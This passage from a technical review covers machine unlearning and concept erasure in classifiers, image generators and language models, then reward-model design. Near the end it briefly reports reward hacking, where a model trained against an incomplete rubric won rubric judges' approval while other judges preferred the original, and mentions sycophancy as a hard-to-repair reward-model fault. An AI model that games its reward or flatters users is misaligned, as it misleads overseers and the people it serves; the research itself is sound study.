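| Truck, after removing automobiles | 83% | 13% |
| Baby, man and woman, after removing boys and girls | 36% | 6% |

Working backward from the retained accuracies instead gives the same figures to within a tenth of a point. All the figures are for training pictures, and the retrained networks correctly classify at least 98% of the retained ones.

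This comparison is the best evidence that a broad training label makes removal more damaging, because the pictures, the architecture and the unlearning method are the same in each row. The class-trained networks did better even though they forgot more, recognizing 2% of the boys and girls afterward compared with 8% for the superclass network. Their test was also stricter, because mistaking a man for a woman counts as an error with class labels but not with superclass labels.

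The siblings' fall to 6% in the superclass network is weaker evidence that coarse training had merged the features. That network uses a single score for all people, and gradient ascent pushes the score down directly, so the siblings would be harmed even if their features were as distinct as in the network trained on 100 classes. To separate the two causes, researchers could keep the layers trained on 100 classes, fit a new head with 20 labels on top, and run the same ascent. If the siblings then fell to 6%, the cause would be the shared label. If they stayed near 36%, it would be the features. Removal also did damage in the network trained on fine labels, where babies, men and women had their own labels but still lost some 60 points, presumably because they look like boys and girls.

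Two other papers removed a class from both kinds of model, but report only averages over everything retained. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MeGU*, removed the rocket class from vision transformers. Two older unlearning methods lowered retained accuracy by 1.4 and 1.7 points in the model trained on classes, and by about 2.5 and 3.7 points in the model trained on superclasses. Wang and colleagues attribute the losses in the superclass model to features that rockets share with the rest of their superclass. That may be right, but the averages can't confirm it, because a model would lose about 3.7 points if it failed on nearly every picture of the four other classes in that superclass and on nothing else, or if it failed on one picture in 27 of every retained class.

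In experiments by Cheng, Huang and colleagues, using gradient ascent to remove one class from a ResNet-18 trained on the classes of CIFAR-100 lowered accuracy on the remaining data by 7 points. Using it to remove rockets from a ResNet-18 trained on the superclasses lowered that accuracy by 22 points. Only 4 of the 99 remaining classes share a superclass with rockets, so even if the model got all of those wrong, average accuracy would fall by only about 4 points. Most of the drop must therefore have come from classes in other superclasses. This suggests that removal was harder in the coarse model, but mostly not because of damage to the other classes in the rocket's superclass.

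Better methods avoided nearly all of this loss. Retained accuracy was 85.3% before the removal and 84.8% after SalUn, which changes only the weights that matter most for the forget set. It was 84.3% after the paper's own method, MU-Mis, which makes the correct label's score less sensitive to small changes in a forgotten picture, relative to the score for another label. MU-Mis needs no retained pictures. If its one-point loss fell entirely on the four siblings, each would lose about 24 points, so they could be badly damaged even though the average loss is small.

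### Measuring the siblings directly

Cheng, Li and colleagues avoid the problem by splitting the retained pictures into siblings and remote categories and scoring them separately. In one experiment, they grouped the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, a photo collection, into ten superclasses and trained a vision transformer to predict these. They then removed dogs from "mammals". Accuracy on new pictures was as follows:

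| Method | Dogs | Other mammals | Remote categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 89% | 95% | 93% |
| Gradient ascent | 2% | 17% | 76% |
| DELETE | 0% | 37% | 90% |
| SalUn | 6% | 56% | 73% |
| SCRUB | 7% | 82% | 88% |
| Their two-stage method | 3% | 91% | 89% |

Gradient ascent lowered accuracy by 78 points on the other mammals and by 17 points on the remote categories. An average over all the remaining classes can hide damage to closely related ones. Cheng, Li and colleagues used DELETE, which trains the model on targets taken from its own earlier outputs, to remove aquarium fish from a ResNet-18 trained on the CIFAR-100 superclasses. Accuracy on the other fish fell from 80% to 3%, while the average over all 99 remaining classes fell only from 85% to 79%.

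When SCRUB removes a subcategory, models with the same coarse labels can lose very different amounts of accuracy on its sibling subcategories. SCRUB trains the model to match its original outputs on retained pictures and diverge from them on forgotten ones. When it removed aquarium fish from the ResNet-18, accuracy on the other fish fell from 80% to 55%. In a vision transformer with the same labels and pictures, that accuracy fell from 92% to 90%.

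A test with text is closer to a mistake a developer might need to correct. Cheng, Li and colleagues trained a language classifier to separate toxic sentences from normal ones, but labeled every sentence about LGBTQ people as normal, whether it was toxic or harmless. Before the correction, the classifier misclassified 78% of the toxic sentences about this group as normal. The two-stage method reduced this to 14%, while accuracy on the harmless sentences about the group fell from 95% to 86%.

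Full retraining without the mislabeled sentences did even better than the two-stage method. On the training sentences, it marked 9% of the toxic ones as normal, compared with 12% for the two-stage method, and classified 94% of the harmless ones correctly, compared with 89%. Here the retrained reference model also behaves as the developer wants, probably because toxic sentences about other groups teach it the right answer.

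None of these experiments has a control trained on fine labels, so they measure how much removing one subcategory damages its siblings in a model trained on coarse labels, but not how much of that damage the coarse labels caused. The models' training was also not purely coarse. The ResNet-18 started from weights trained on ImageNet, whose labels distinguish several kinds of fish, and then trained for 30 epochs on the superclasses at a low learning rate. Its features may well have kept much of the finer structure, in which case the damage more likely comes from the shared output label than from the features.

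### Removing first and repairing afterward

The two-stage method starts by letting the siblings go. It raises the loss on the forget set as far as it can while holding the loss on the remote categories at its original value. If v is the amount by which the remote loss has risen, the first stage minimizes

−L_forget + λv + (μ/2)v².

The multiplier λ starts at zero and changes by μv after each step, so the penalty keeps growing as long as the remote loss is too high. The formula does not include the siblings. After this stage on CIFAR-100, the model could no longer recognize aquarium fish, and it correctly classified only 0.1% of the training pictures of their siblings, the other fish.

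The second stage restores the model's performance on the sibling categories. It computes the weight change that would most reduce the loss on them, then removes any component that would alter the loss on the forget set or the remote categories. For small steps, those two losses stay almost constant while performance on the siblings improves.

But the model can start recognizing the fish again even if their average loss stays constant. Suppose two pictures of aquarium fish each have a loss of 5, and the repair changes these to 0.1 and 9.9. The average is still 5, but the model now recognizes one of the two. Cheng, Li and colleagues found that the model again recognized the forgotten pictures that looked most like the siblings, while its loss on the others rose and kept the average constant. They therefore also penalize changes in the distribution of losses. They sort the losses before and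 after the repair, pair them in order, and take the square root of the average squared difference, which is the Wasserstein-2 distance. In the example this distance is 4.9, so the change would be penalized even though the average is the same.

The penalty lowers accuracy on the other fish. Without it, the model again recognized 19% of the forgotten training pictures, but classified 87% of the new pictures of other fish correctly. With it, the model recognized none of the forgotten training pictures, and accuracy on the other fish was 78%, close to the original 80%. Cheng, Li and colleagues did nearly as well with a simpler approach, protecting the other fish along with the remote categories from the start. The model then recognized 73% of the other fish and still recognized 5% of new aquarium fish, compared with 2% under the full method.

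The two-stage method was least successful on photographs of celebrities, where each of the four labels combined sex and smiling. The forget set was a group of women who shared one label but differed in age and glasses from the others with that label. Gradient ascent reduced accuracy to zero on both the forget set and its siblings, the other photographs with the same label. The two-stage method reduced accuracy on the siblings from 90% to 75%. Afterward, the model still gave the old label to only 2% of the forgotten training photographs, but to 25% of new photographs of the same kind. The model seems to have partly learned which individual photographs to reject, which would not help a developer who wants to change how it treats the whole group.

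The repair requires someone to know which pictures are siblings, but some mistakes are acceptable. It still performed well when the researchers moved a random 20% of the siblings into the remote set. They also selected siblings automatically, by choosing the retained pictures that appeared most often among the 20 nearest neighbors of a forgotten picture in the model's features, and report comparable results. This helps a developer who has labels for the forget set but not for its siblings. The whole procedure took 14 minutes, compared with 70 for retraining.

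### Changing the picture instead of the weights

ERASE, the method of Chakrabarti and Baranwal, adds a fixed pattern to the classifier's input. For each subclass, they compute which small change to the pixels raises the loss on the superclass label, and average the signs of these changes over the training pictures. This gives a direction u for girls and a direction v for the other people. The edited picture is

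x′ = x + ‖x‖(aᵤu − aᵥv),

where ‖x‖ is the overall size of the pixel values. The first term pushes girls out of "people", and the second helps to keep the siblings in. Only the two numbers aᵤ and aᵥ need tuning. When a picture arrives, the classifier first labels it as usual. If the answer is "people", the system adds the pattern and runs the classifier again.

A theorem gives conditions under which this works. With K superclasses, the model is certain to stop classifying a picture as "people" if the picture's loss on that label rises above log K, because the label's probability is then below 1/K, so another label must have a higher one. The model is certain to keep classifying it as "people" if the loss remains below log 2, because the label's probability is then above one half. With 20 superclasses, the thresholds are 3.0 and 0.69, and the theorem guarantees neither outcome for losses between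 them.

On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, ERASE reduced accuracy on the forgotten subclass from 83% to 29% and on its siblings from 83% to 76%, while the other categories hardly changed. These are averages over many subclasses, with standard deviations of 18 points for the forgotten subclass and 14 for the siblings. Gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retained pictures did slightly better on both, at 26% and 79%. So part of the damage from plain gradient ascent comes from leaving out the retained pictures, which a developer can fix without a special method. On Tiny ImageNet, however, the combined method forgot more than ERASE but cut accuracy on all retained pictures from 83% to 67%, while ERASE kept it at 83%.

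ERASE is poorly suited to deletion requests because the weights still contain whatever the classifier learned from the deleted pictures, and anyone who has the weights can skip the added pattern. This does not matter for a filing rule, but 29% of the pictures of girls would stay misfiled.

The experiment also tests whether the model still distinguishes subclasses within a superclass. ERASE adds the same pattern, scaled only for brightness, to every picture that the classifier first labels "people". If most pictures of girls then leave the category and most pictures of boys stay, the unchanged classifier must still respond to the two differently. But that difference could come from earlier training, because Chakrabarti and Baranwal started with publicly available pretrained networks and trained them on superclasses for only five epochs. They did not run the same test on a network trained only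 on superclasses, or on one trained on the finer classes.

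## Why do concept edits spill over even in models trained on fine-grained objectives?

Fine-grained training targets don't prevent concept edits from damaging sibling concepts. Text and image generators come close to having no coarse labels, since their targets specify every token or every point of a picture. Yet some methods that erase horses from an image generator also ruin its images of donkeys. Some of the spill-over must therefore have causes other than coarse labels, such as similarities between the concepts, the way the training data present them, or the edit itself.

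### Telling concepts apart without storing them apart

*You Can't Have It Both Ways* gives the training loss of a text-to-image diffusion model, which in slightly different notation is

‖n − n_θ(z_t, t, e)‖².

Here z_t is a compressed picture with noise n mixed in, t is the step of the noising process, and e is the numerical representation of the caption. The network n_θ predicts the noise. If it confused horses with donkeys, it would predict badly on both, so the loss rewards it for telling them apart, which training with a single label for both animals would not do. But the loss doesn't reward the network for using separate features. Horses and donkeys both have hooves and manes and often stand in fields, and a feature that helps to draw both lowers the loss on both.

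An edit that acts on these shared features also affects donkeys, as with gradient ascent on the classifiers, even if a boundary could separate the two animals perfectly. Restricting the edit to what distinguishes the two animals would avoid this.

### How much of the horse belongs to the mare

The researchers behind *You Can't Have It Both Ways* measure this sharing with an entanglement coefficient, κ. They gave an image generator, Stable Diffusion v1.4, 50 prompts for each concept, using the same 50 sentences and changing only the concept word. Halfway through the generation of each picture, they recorded the activations at a middle layer where the text influences the image. The activations of one concept fill a region of the space of possible activations, and

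κ = (volume of the target's region that other concepts also occupy) / (volume of the target's region).

These volumes can't be computed directly in so many dimensions, so κ is estimated by counting points. The estimate is the share of the target's 50 activations that lie close to an activation of some neighboring concept. "Close" means no farther apart than the median distance between two of the target's own activations. The neighbors are chosen from ten related concepts by keeping those whose average activation is near the target's.

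| Target | Estimated κ | Neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.89 | Puppy, labrador, husky, beagle, retriever |
| Bear | 0.82 | Grizzly, panda, polar bear, koala, cub |
| Horse | 0.81 | Pony, mare, donkey, stallion, foal, zebra, mule |
| Cat | 0.77 | Kitten, lynx, leopard, tiger, cheetah |
| Castle | 0.27 | Fortress, palace, citadel, keep, manor, cathedral |

The number of neighbors matters little. "Mare" alone covers 78% of the horse activations, and adding the other six neighbors raises this only to 81%. Each of the castle's six neighbors covers between 5% and 12%. The ranking of targets by κ is fairly stable across layers and steps, but the values vary. The estimate for "castle" falls from 0.77 early in the generation of a picture to 0.20 near the end. A developer could use κ to compare targets within one model, but κ is not a fixed property of a concept.

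### A limit on clean erasure, and what it assumes

The study also derives a minimum amount of damage. Let ε be the highest probability, over all prompts, that the edited model still draws the target. Let γ be the average distance by which the edit moves the activations for prompts about other concepts. The theorem states that

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L.

If an activation moves by a distance of 1, the probability that the concept appears in the picture changes by at most L. Before the edit, a prompt in the target's region produces the target, and afterward it does so with probability at most ε. The edit must therefore have moved the prompt's activation by at least (1 − ε)/L. A share κ of the region also belongs to other concepts, so the edit moves their activations there too.

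The researchers estimated L at about 0.174 by varying the unedited model's prompts. With ε at 0.05, activations in the target's region must move by at least 5.5. Multiplying by κ gives an average of at least 4.9 for the concepts around "dog" and 1.5 for those around "castle". If κ is above zero, an edit cannot both erase the target perfectly and preserve the surrounding concepts perfectly.

The theorem depends on the second step, which assumes that erasing horses moves the activation of every prompt in the horse region, including any donkey prompt that lands there. But an edit could move the horse prompt's activation without moving the donkey prompt's by also using the word "donkey" in the prompt and what other layers compute. The theorem therefore applies only to edits that treat prompts alike when their activations at the chosen layer are alike.

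The proof also assumes that a share κ of the target's region amounts to at least the same share of all prompts about other concepts. That is a strong assumption for a model that can draw thousands of things unrelated to horses.

The measurements support a weaker version of the theorem. TRUST retrains only the neurons most associated with the target. When it erased horses, it moved activations by an average of 15.8 for horses, 8.8 for ponies, donkeys and deer, and 3.1 for castles and cars. Related concepts moved much more than unrelated ones, but only about half as far as the target. For STEREO, the most aggressive method in the study, damage was nearly proportional to κ. The neighbors of "dog" moved 3.4 times as far as those of "castle", and κ is 3.3 times as large. With ESD, an older method that trains the model to treat the target's name like a neutral prompt, they moved only 1.8 times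 as far.

### Thirteen methods and five targets

The researchers compared thirteen erasure methods on the five targets. They generated around 200 pictures for most kinds of prompt and had a separate model, CLIP, assign each picture one of 65 labels. Some prompts named the target. Others only hinted at it, like "a jockey at the racetrack" for a horse. A third kind named a neighbor. Six of the methods give a good idea of the range:

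| Method | Target missing when named | Target appears when only hinted at | Neighbors preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0% | 58.7% | 100% |
| UCE | 80.6% | 10.5% | 88.6% |
| SEOT | 82.6% | 24.5% | 85.1% |
| SAFREE | 91.4% | 8.4% | 64.7% |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5% | 9.0% | 71.5% |
| SLD | 99.6% | 0.5% | 58.8% |
| STEREO | 99.8% | 3.5% | 18.0% |

Averaged over the targets, no method removed more than 90% of the target while preserving more than 80% of the neighbors. TRUST came close, removing 94% of the target and preserving 76% of the neighbors. Whether a method changes the weights made little difference. SEOT and SLD both leave the weights unchanged, but many horses still appear with SEOT, while SLD loses many neighbors. Unrelated concepts survived well under every method except STEREO, so most of the damage was to neighboring concepts.

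*You Can't Have It Both Ways* also gives results for each target for seven of the methods. Only "castle" passed both thresholds, when SEOT removed it from 98% of the pictures and preserved 98% of its neighbors. The researchers later tested four methods on snakes, fish, trees, butterflies and cars. Only ESD on snakes passed, with 98% removal and 81% preservation. Snakes have the lowest κ of these five targets, at 0.37.

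### When a neighbor is part of the target

Successful erasure should cause some of this damage. All five neighbors of "dog" are dogs. The theorem defines erasure as a low probability of drawing the target for any prompt, and a model that can no longer draw dogs can't draw beagles either. The scoring obscures this because CLIP picks only one label per picture, so a picture labeled "beagle" counts as free of dogs in the removal test and as a preserved neighbor in the damage test.

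Among the four animals, the share of neighbors that are examples of the target rises with κ, from one in five for "cat" (the kitten) to four in seven for "horse", four in five for "bear" and all five for "dog". The share of neighbors that STEREO preserved falls in the same order, from 28% to 15%, 14% and 2%. Four targets are too few to separate the two explanations, but the five later targets offer a partial check because nearly all their neighbors are kinds of the target. Among these, κ ranges from 0.37 to 0.83, yet the average share of neighbors preserved falls only from 65% to 59%. Entanglement may therefore matter less than the first five targets suggest.

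Erasing a concept can damage its siblings. Four of the five neighbors of "cat" are other species (lynx, leopard, tiger and cheetah), and the fifth is "kitten". If each neighbor had the same number of test pictures, STEREO preserved at most 35% of the pictures of the other species, and it reached that figure only if it destroyed every kitten. AdvUnlearn erased cats completely but preserved 72% of all the neighbors, so much of STEREO's damage comes from the method rather than from the resemblance between cats and tigers.

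Tan and Gong (2025), in *Lifting Data-Tracing Machine Unlearning to Knowledge-Tracing for Foundation Models*, avoid the ambiguity by specifying in the request which level of the category hierarchy to forget and which to keep. In their example, a car manufacturer discontinues a car model and asks for its removal from CLIP, which matches pictures to descriptions. CLIP should no longer identify that specific car model, but it should still recognize the vehicle as a car and identify other car models. They set up the same task with dog breeds, where an AI model has to forget "pointer" but keep "dog". The unlearner has no access to CLIP's training data, so it collects new pictures of the target from labeled datasets and uses no retain set.

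Tan and Gong report that many existing unlearning methods work in this setting but leave room for improvement. They also point out that requests often don't specify exactly what the model should forget. Someone who asks a model to forget a public figure has not said whether it should also forget what that person did. In such cases, the amount of spillover is undefined until someone decides what the edit should have covered.

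### The same concept in different models

If resemblance between concepts were the whole explanation, the same edit should do similar damage in every model. It does not. The researchers used ESD to erase dogs from three image generators:

| Generator | Dogs removed | Neighbors of "dog" preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 75% | 94% |
| SDXL | 77% | 77% |
| FLUX | 78% | 36% |

Dogs resemble puppies equally in all three cases, and ESD removed nearly the same share of them in each, so the large difference in damage must come from the generators or from how ESD interacts with them. The generators differ in training data, size and architecture, so we can't tell the cause from this comparison. CLIP may also find some generators' pictures easier to label than others'.

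The text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers, is one possible source of the spillover. In SDXL's CLIP encoder, nine of ten concepts overlapped completely with their neighbors, but in the part of SDXL that generates the image, only three of the ten overlapped at all. In FLUX's T5 encoder, none of the five main targets overlapped with its neighbors, yet edits to FLUX did the most damage. Overlap can therefore disappear between one part of a model and the next, and edits can still do damage when the text encoder keeps concepts separate. This suggests that entanglement is not a property of the concepts alone.

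### Removing golden retrievers with two labels

*Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) adds a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to an image generator. The autoencoder rewrites the generator's activations as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero, and reconstructs the activations from that list. To suppress a concept, the developer finds the features most specific to it and multiplies them by a negative number while the generator runs. The generator's weights stay the same.

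An ordinary sparse autoencoder has an extremely fine target, since it must reproduce every number in the activation. It still shares features between related concepts, because a feature that serves several of them makes reconstruction cheaper. Kim and colleagues therefore add a contrastive loss:

L_total = L_reconstruction + λ · L_contrastive.

The new term is a version of the supervised contrastive loss that pulled siblings together in a CIFAR-100 classifier. Here the target and its relatives have different labels, so the loss pushes their features apart. It gives more weight to the parts of each picture that the generator associates with the concept's name, so that the background counts for less. The full method, called SAEParate, also adds a layer to the encoder.

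In one test, researchers removed the concept of golden retrievers from a model while trying to keep 13 other breeds. The contrastive loss used only two labels, "forget" for golden retrievers and "retain" for all the other breeds.

| Method | Golden retrievers removed | Accuracy on the 13 other breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sparse autoencoder | 75% | 33% |
| TRUST | 100% | 69% |
| SAEParate | 100% | 77% |

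Kim and colleagues give no accuracy for the unedited generator, so some of the missing 23 points may come from breeds that it already drew badly or that the classifier confused. The comparison between the methods still holds, and it shows that a useful target may need little detail. The two labels are coarse, since they merge 13 breeds into one group, but they make the one distinction that this correction depends on.

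Another of their experiments comes closer to testing the objective. They removed objects such as dogs or towers using four versions of the autoencoder, with the same generator and removal procedure. The ordinary version removed 58% of the target objects, the version with only the extra layer 48%, the version with only the contrastive loss 84%, and the version with both 96%. The contrastive loss on its own lowered accuracy on other objects from 97% to 95% and on artistic styles from 97% to 92%. Training the ordinary autoencoder for 40 epochs instead of 5 did not help. So a training target that separates concepts made them easier to remove, even though the original training target already specified many more values.

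The difference between SAEParate and the ordinary autoencoder was largest when the target combined a style and an object, such as cartoon dogs. The generator then has to keep cartoon flowers and dogs in other styles. On the two measures of how well it keeps such partial matches, the ordinary autoencoder scored 17% and 76%, while SAEParate scored 93% and 92%. The gain did not fully carry over to a newer generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium Turbo, where SAEParate raised removal from 43% to 72% but lowered accuracy on other objects from 71% to 60%.

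This evidence concerns the objective of the added network, not the generator's. Training the added network required forget and retain labels, and in the dog experiment those labels already named the breed to remove. The result therefore does not show that training the generator itself on finer captions would make later edits cleaner. Like ERASE, the method leaves the original weights unchanged, so it is unsuitable for deletion requests.

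### The same facts in different words

In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) kept the facts fixed and varied how the training text expressed them. They used 862 facts about the families and lives of 100 invented people, and 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Because the people don't exist, the language models could not have learned about them earlier. The main models were Llama2-7B and Gemma2-2B. A newer model, Qwen3-4B, gave broadly the same results.

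In the simplest version of the training text, each fact has its own sentence, such as one stating that Richard Perry is Reid Perry's father. In others, some or all facts appear in three paraphrases. In the paragraph version, one passage covers everything about a person, so one sentence may name Richard Perry's wife and four children. A final version keeps the paragraph but gives each fact a separate sentence. For the invented people, the objective is always next-token prediction over the whole text.

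After training, Wu and colleagues removed 100 of the 862 facts, using descriptions that the model had not seen. One method was gradient ascent. The other, called a task vector, first trains a copy of the model to overfit the unwanted facts and then moves the original weights the opposite way:

θ_unlearned = θ − α(θ_overfit − θ).

A larger α removes more, as do more steps of gradient ascent. Each strength gives two scores, the average probability that the model correctly completes a new description of a forgotten fact and the same average for retained facts. Dividing both scores by their starting values and plotting the retained score against the forgotten score gives a trade-off curve. An area of 1 under this curve would mean that the model loses all the unwanted facts before it loses any others, and 0.5 means that both fade at the same rate.

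These are the areas for gradient ascent with three new descriptions of each unwanted fact:

| How the training text presents the facts | Llama2-7B, people | Gemma2-2B, people | Qwen3-4B, people | Llama2-7B, authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence per fact | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Paraphrases of forgotten facts only | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Paraphrases of retained facts only | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
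| Paraphrases of all facts | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Paragraphs | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Paragraphs, removing everything about a person | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Paragraphs with one sentence per fact | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.58 | – |

Removal hardly works when a paragraph mixes facts to be forgotten with facts to be retained. Llama2-7B and Gemma2-2B lose the facts about people that they should keep at least as fast as those they should forget. Facts about authors look like an exception at 0.58, but the figure is 0.51 with the task vector. Giving each fact its own sentence recovers most of what was lost with the mixed paragraph, even though the same facts still appear next to each other. Wu and colleagues suspect that a model trained on mixed paragraphs ties all the facts to the person's name, so editing one affects the others. They did not examine the models' internals to check.

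Removing everything about a person also works better than removing scattered facts. This comparison uses the same trained model for both requests, so it shows that success depends on which facts a request covers as well as on how the model was trained.

Training the classifiers on the retained pictures during removal prevented much of the damage to siblings, but training on retained facts helps less in Llama2-7B. With a method that raises the loss on the forgotten facts and lowers it on the retained ones, the area was still only 0.52 for paragraphs about people, compared with 0.65 for paragraphs with separate sentences.

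Training on three paraphrases of a fact makes it harder to erase, which hinders editing if the fact is unwanted and helps if it should be kept. When every fact has three paraphrases, the area usually rises a little instead of the two effects canceling out. Wu and colleagues attribute the rise to better organized knowledge. Repetition could also explain part of it, because the model is trained on each fact three times as often in each pass over the data. A control group trained on the same sentence repeated three times would separate the two explanations.

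The benefit of paraphrasing everything also shrinks in absolute terms. Before removal, Llama2-7B completed new descriptions of facts about people with an average probability of 0.47 after training on single sentences and 0.68 after training on paraphrases. After gradient ascent lowered the forgotten facts to 0.10, the retained facts were at 0.17 and 0.18, respectively. Retained facts had a higher probability after training on separate sentences than on mixed paragraphs (0.18 compared with 0.11), but they lost most of their original probability in every version.

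The paragraphs may also have taught the facts less well. In an earlier version of the study, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) report that Llama2-7B had a starting probability of 0.46 after training on paragraphs, about the same as for single sentences and well below the 0.68 for paraphrases. Dividing by the starting values adjusts for the lower level, but not for any difference in how the model stored the facts.

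### Memorization, training order and delayed generalization

The gap between a model's probabilities for familiar and new descriptions of the same facts is a rough measure of memorization. After training on single sentences, Llama2-7B completed the training sentences about people with a probability of 0.95 and new descriptions with 0.47. For sentences about authors, the probabilities were 0.99 and 0.12. The model had learned the wording much better than the facts. Wu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhao and colleagues, which found that data are harder to unlearn when they are more strongly memorized or more entangled with the retained data. The results for paraphrased targets and mixed paragraphs fit both findings, although Zhao and colleagues studied the removal of training examples rather than facts.

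The order in which a model learns facts could also matter. If it builds later knowledge on earlier knowledge, early facts would be harder to remove without disturbing others. The experiments with invented people can't test this because the models learned all of those facts in a final round of training, after they had learned ordinary language, and were edited soon afterward. Facts scattered through the original training data might behave differently. Wu and colleagues leave that case open because nobody outside the developers can see most of those data and training a large model from scratch is expensive.

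Delayed generalization, often called grokking, is when some networks fit their training examples early but handle new ones only much later. If better organized knowledge is easier to remove, a model at this later stage might be easier to correct than one that has only memorized. The invented facts would be a good test because the gap between old and new descriptions is so large, but the models trained for only four to eight epochs. A proper test would save copies of one model throughout a much longer run and apply the same removal to each.

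Longer training could also make correction harder. The CIFAR-100 network trained on superclasses with a contrastive loss learned finer structure but later lost much of it, so an earlier correction would have had more of that structure to use. The best time to edit a model may therefore be before training finishes if the target is coarse, and after the model stops relying on memorized examples if the target is fine. Both are guesses that need to be tested by editing the saved copies.

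### What remains of the claim about objectives

Whether a model entangles concepts doesn't depend only on how fine-grained its training targets are. Next-token prediction is fine-grained for every version of the invented facts, yet removal ranges from nearly useless to moderately selective depending on how the sentences are written. This comparison doesn't fully separate data from objective, because in a language model the text is both the input and the target. But rewording the sentences changes neither the loss function nor how finely it distinguishes one token from another.

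The evidence better fits the narrower claim that an objective can make later correction easier if it rewards separate features for the cases the correction must treat differently. Predicting each case accurately is not enough. Kim and colleagues' contrastive loss rewards this separation, and it helped even with two labels. A coarse class label discourages separation in one respect, because all cases under that label share a single output score whatever their features.

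None of these studies measures how much a coarse training target adds to the entanglement that similar concepts would have anyway. A fairly simple test would be to train two copies of an image generator on the same pictures of dogs, one with captions that name the breed and one with captions that only say "a dog". Researchers could then remove golden retrievers from both copies using the same example pictures, since the second copy would never have learned the breed's name. If pictures of other breeds got worse by the same amount in both copies, the resemblance between dogs would be the main cause. If they got worse by more in the second copy, the coarse captions would account for the difference.

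## Is a reward model that gives one overall score harder to repair?

A reward model that gives one overall score is harder to repair mainly because the developer first has to find the criterion that needs changing inside the model. For simple attributes such as length, researchers have found the criterion with fairly little data and changed only the model's last layer. The same kind of edit has failed for sycophancy, and giving each criterion its own score might not fix that fault either.

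### From comparisons to one score

Most reward models learn from comparisons. A judge reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the training target is that choice. To turn choices into scores, developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r is the score of a response, the probability that the judge prefers A to B is

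P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If A scores 2.4 and B scores 1.3, the probability of A is 0.75. The cross-entropy loss is then 0.29 if the judge chose A and 1.39 if the judge chose B. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing.

Suppose response A deserves 3 points for helpfulness and 1 for honesty, and response B deserves 1 and 2. A judge who weights helpfulness at 0.7 and honesty at 0.3 gives A 2.4 and B 1.3, and chooses A. Another judge, with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, gives A 1.4 and B 1.8, and chooses B. The dataset records only each judge's choice, not the weights or the criterion that decided it.

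If the weight on helpfulness is w and the weight on honesty is 1 − w, A leads by 3w − 1. If a judge chooses A, we therefore learn only that w is above one third. More comparisons can narrow the range. If the same judge prefers a response that scores 1 on helpfulness and 2 on honesty to one that scores 2 on helpfulness and 1 on honesty, w must be below one half. A large dataset can thus determine the weights, but only if helpfulness and honesty sometimes favor different responses. The calculation also assumes that someone has scored every response on both criteria, whereas a reward model receives only the text.

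Real responses differ in far more than two ways. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, point out that the standard model treats every difference between two options as an equally plausible reason for the choice. A student who picks Brown University over Penn State probably likes the small classes and doesn't care that Brown comes first in the alphabet, but the standard model contains no such background knowledge. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), reward models compensate by relying on patterns across similar comparisons, and they tend to pick up surface features that merely accompany good responses.

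### What separate scores make easier

Suppose a developer discovers that the reward model gives too much credit to helpful but dishonest answers. If the model scores helpfulness and honesty separately, it might give answer A 3 for helpfulness and 1 for honesty, and answer B 1 for helpfulness and 2 for honesty. With weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on honesty, A beats B by 2.4 to 1.3. The developer can change the weights to 0.2 and 0.8, and B then beats A by 1.8 to 1.4. A model with one overall score outputs only the 2.4 and 1.3, so the developer has no separate honesty weight to change.

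A reward model that gives one overall score may still contain separate information about helpfulness and honesty. A typical reward model computes its score from the features h in its last layer as r = w·h + b, where w is the reward head, which works like a classifier head with a single output. If a model instead has two separate scores, v₁·h for helpfulness and v₂·h for honesty, its total might be (0.7v₁ + 0.3v₂)·h, which has the same form as a single reward head. The two models could give every response the same total, but the developer of the single-score model doesn't know v₁ and v₂. If the developer can find them, subtracting 0.5v₁ from the head and adding 0.5v₂ has the same effect as changing the weights in the two-score model to 0.2 for helpfulness and 0.8 for honesty.

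Training with separate scores therefore shows the developer which direction in the features corresponds to each criterion, and it also encourages the model to represent each criterion in the first place. As with a classifier, editing the head cannot add a distinction that the features lack.

### Finer designs

Several early methods broke the reward into parts. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) groups *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* with Rewarded Soups and MODPO as methods that learn several single-score rewards and combine them. Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022, added written principles. A language model uses them to compare responses, but the reward model trained on those comparisons still gives one score.

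More recent designs make the parts easier to combine or change. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a model that can output either one score or a list of attribute scores. Its loss ignores any attribute that wasn't scored for a given response, so a developer could combine a dataset labeled for honesty with one labeled for helpfulness. *RewardAnything* (2025) presents a reward model that takes principles written in plain language and ranks all the candidate responses in one pass. Repairing such a model could require only adding a sentence to its principles.

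For feedback on parts of an answer, *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) divides each reward among the tokens according to how relevant they are to it. A token's share is

(1 − β) + β · (its relevance / the average relevance).

With β at 0.5, a token that is twice as relevant as average gets 1.5 times the average credit, and an irrelevant token gets half. These multipliers average to 1, so the total credit from each reward stays the same.

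Rubrics separate the criteria most explicitly. The method in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses fixed rules to check criteria where possible, shows the judge only the context it needs for each criterion, and rescales the criteria separately before combining them. A developer can then change one check or weight without changing the others, but only for criteria already in the rubric. In an experiment in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the rubric left out important ways a response could be bad. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's responses, while judges without it preferred the original model's. Checking the listed criteria more accurately did not prevent this disagreement.

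### Several dimensions as a defense against exploitation

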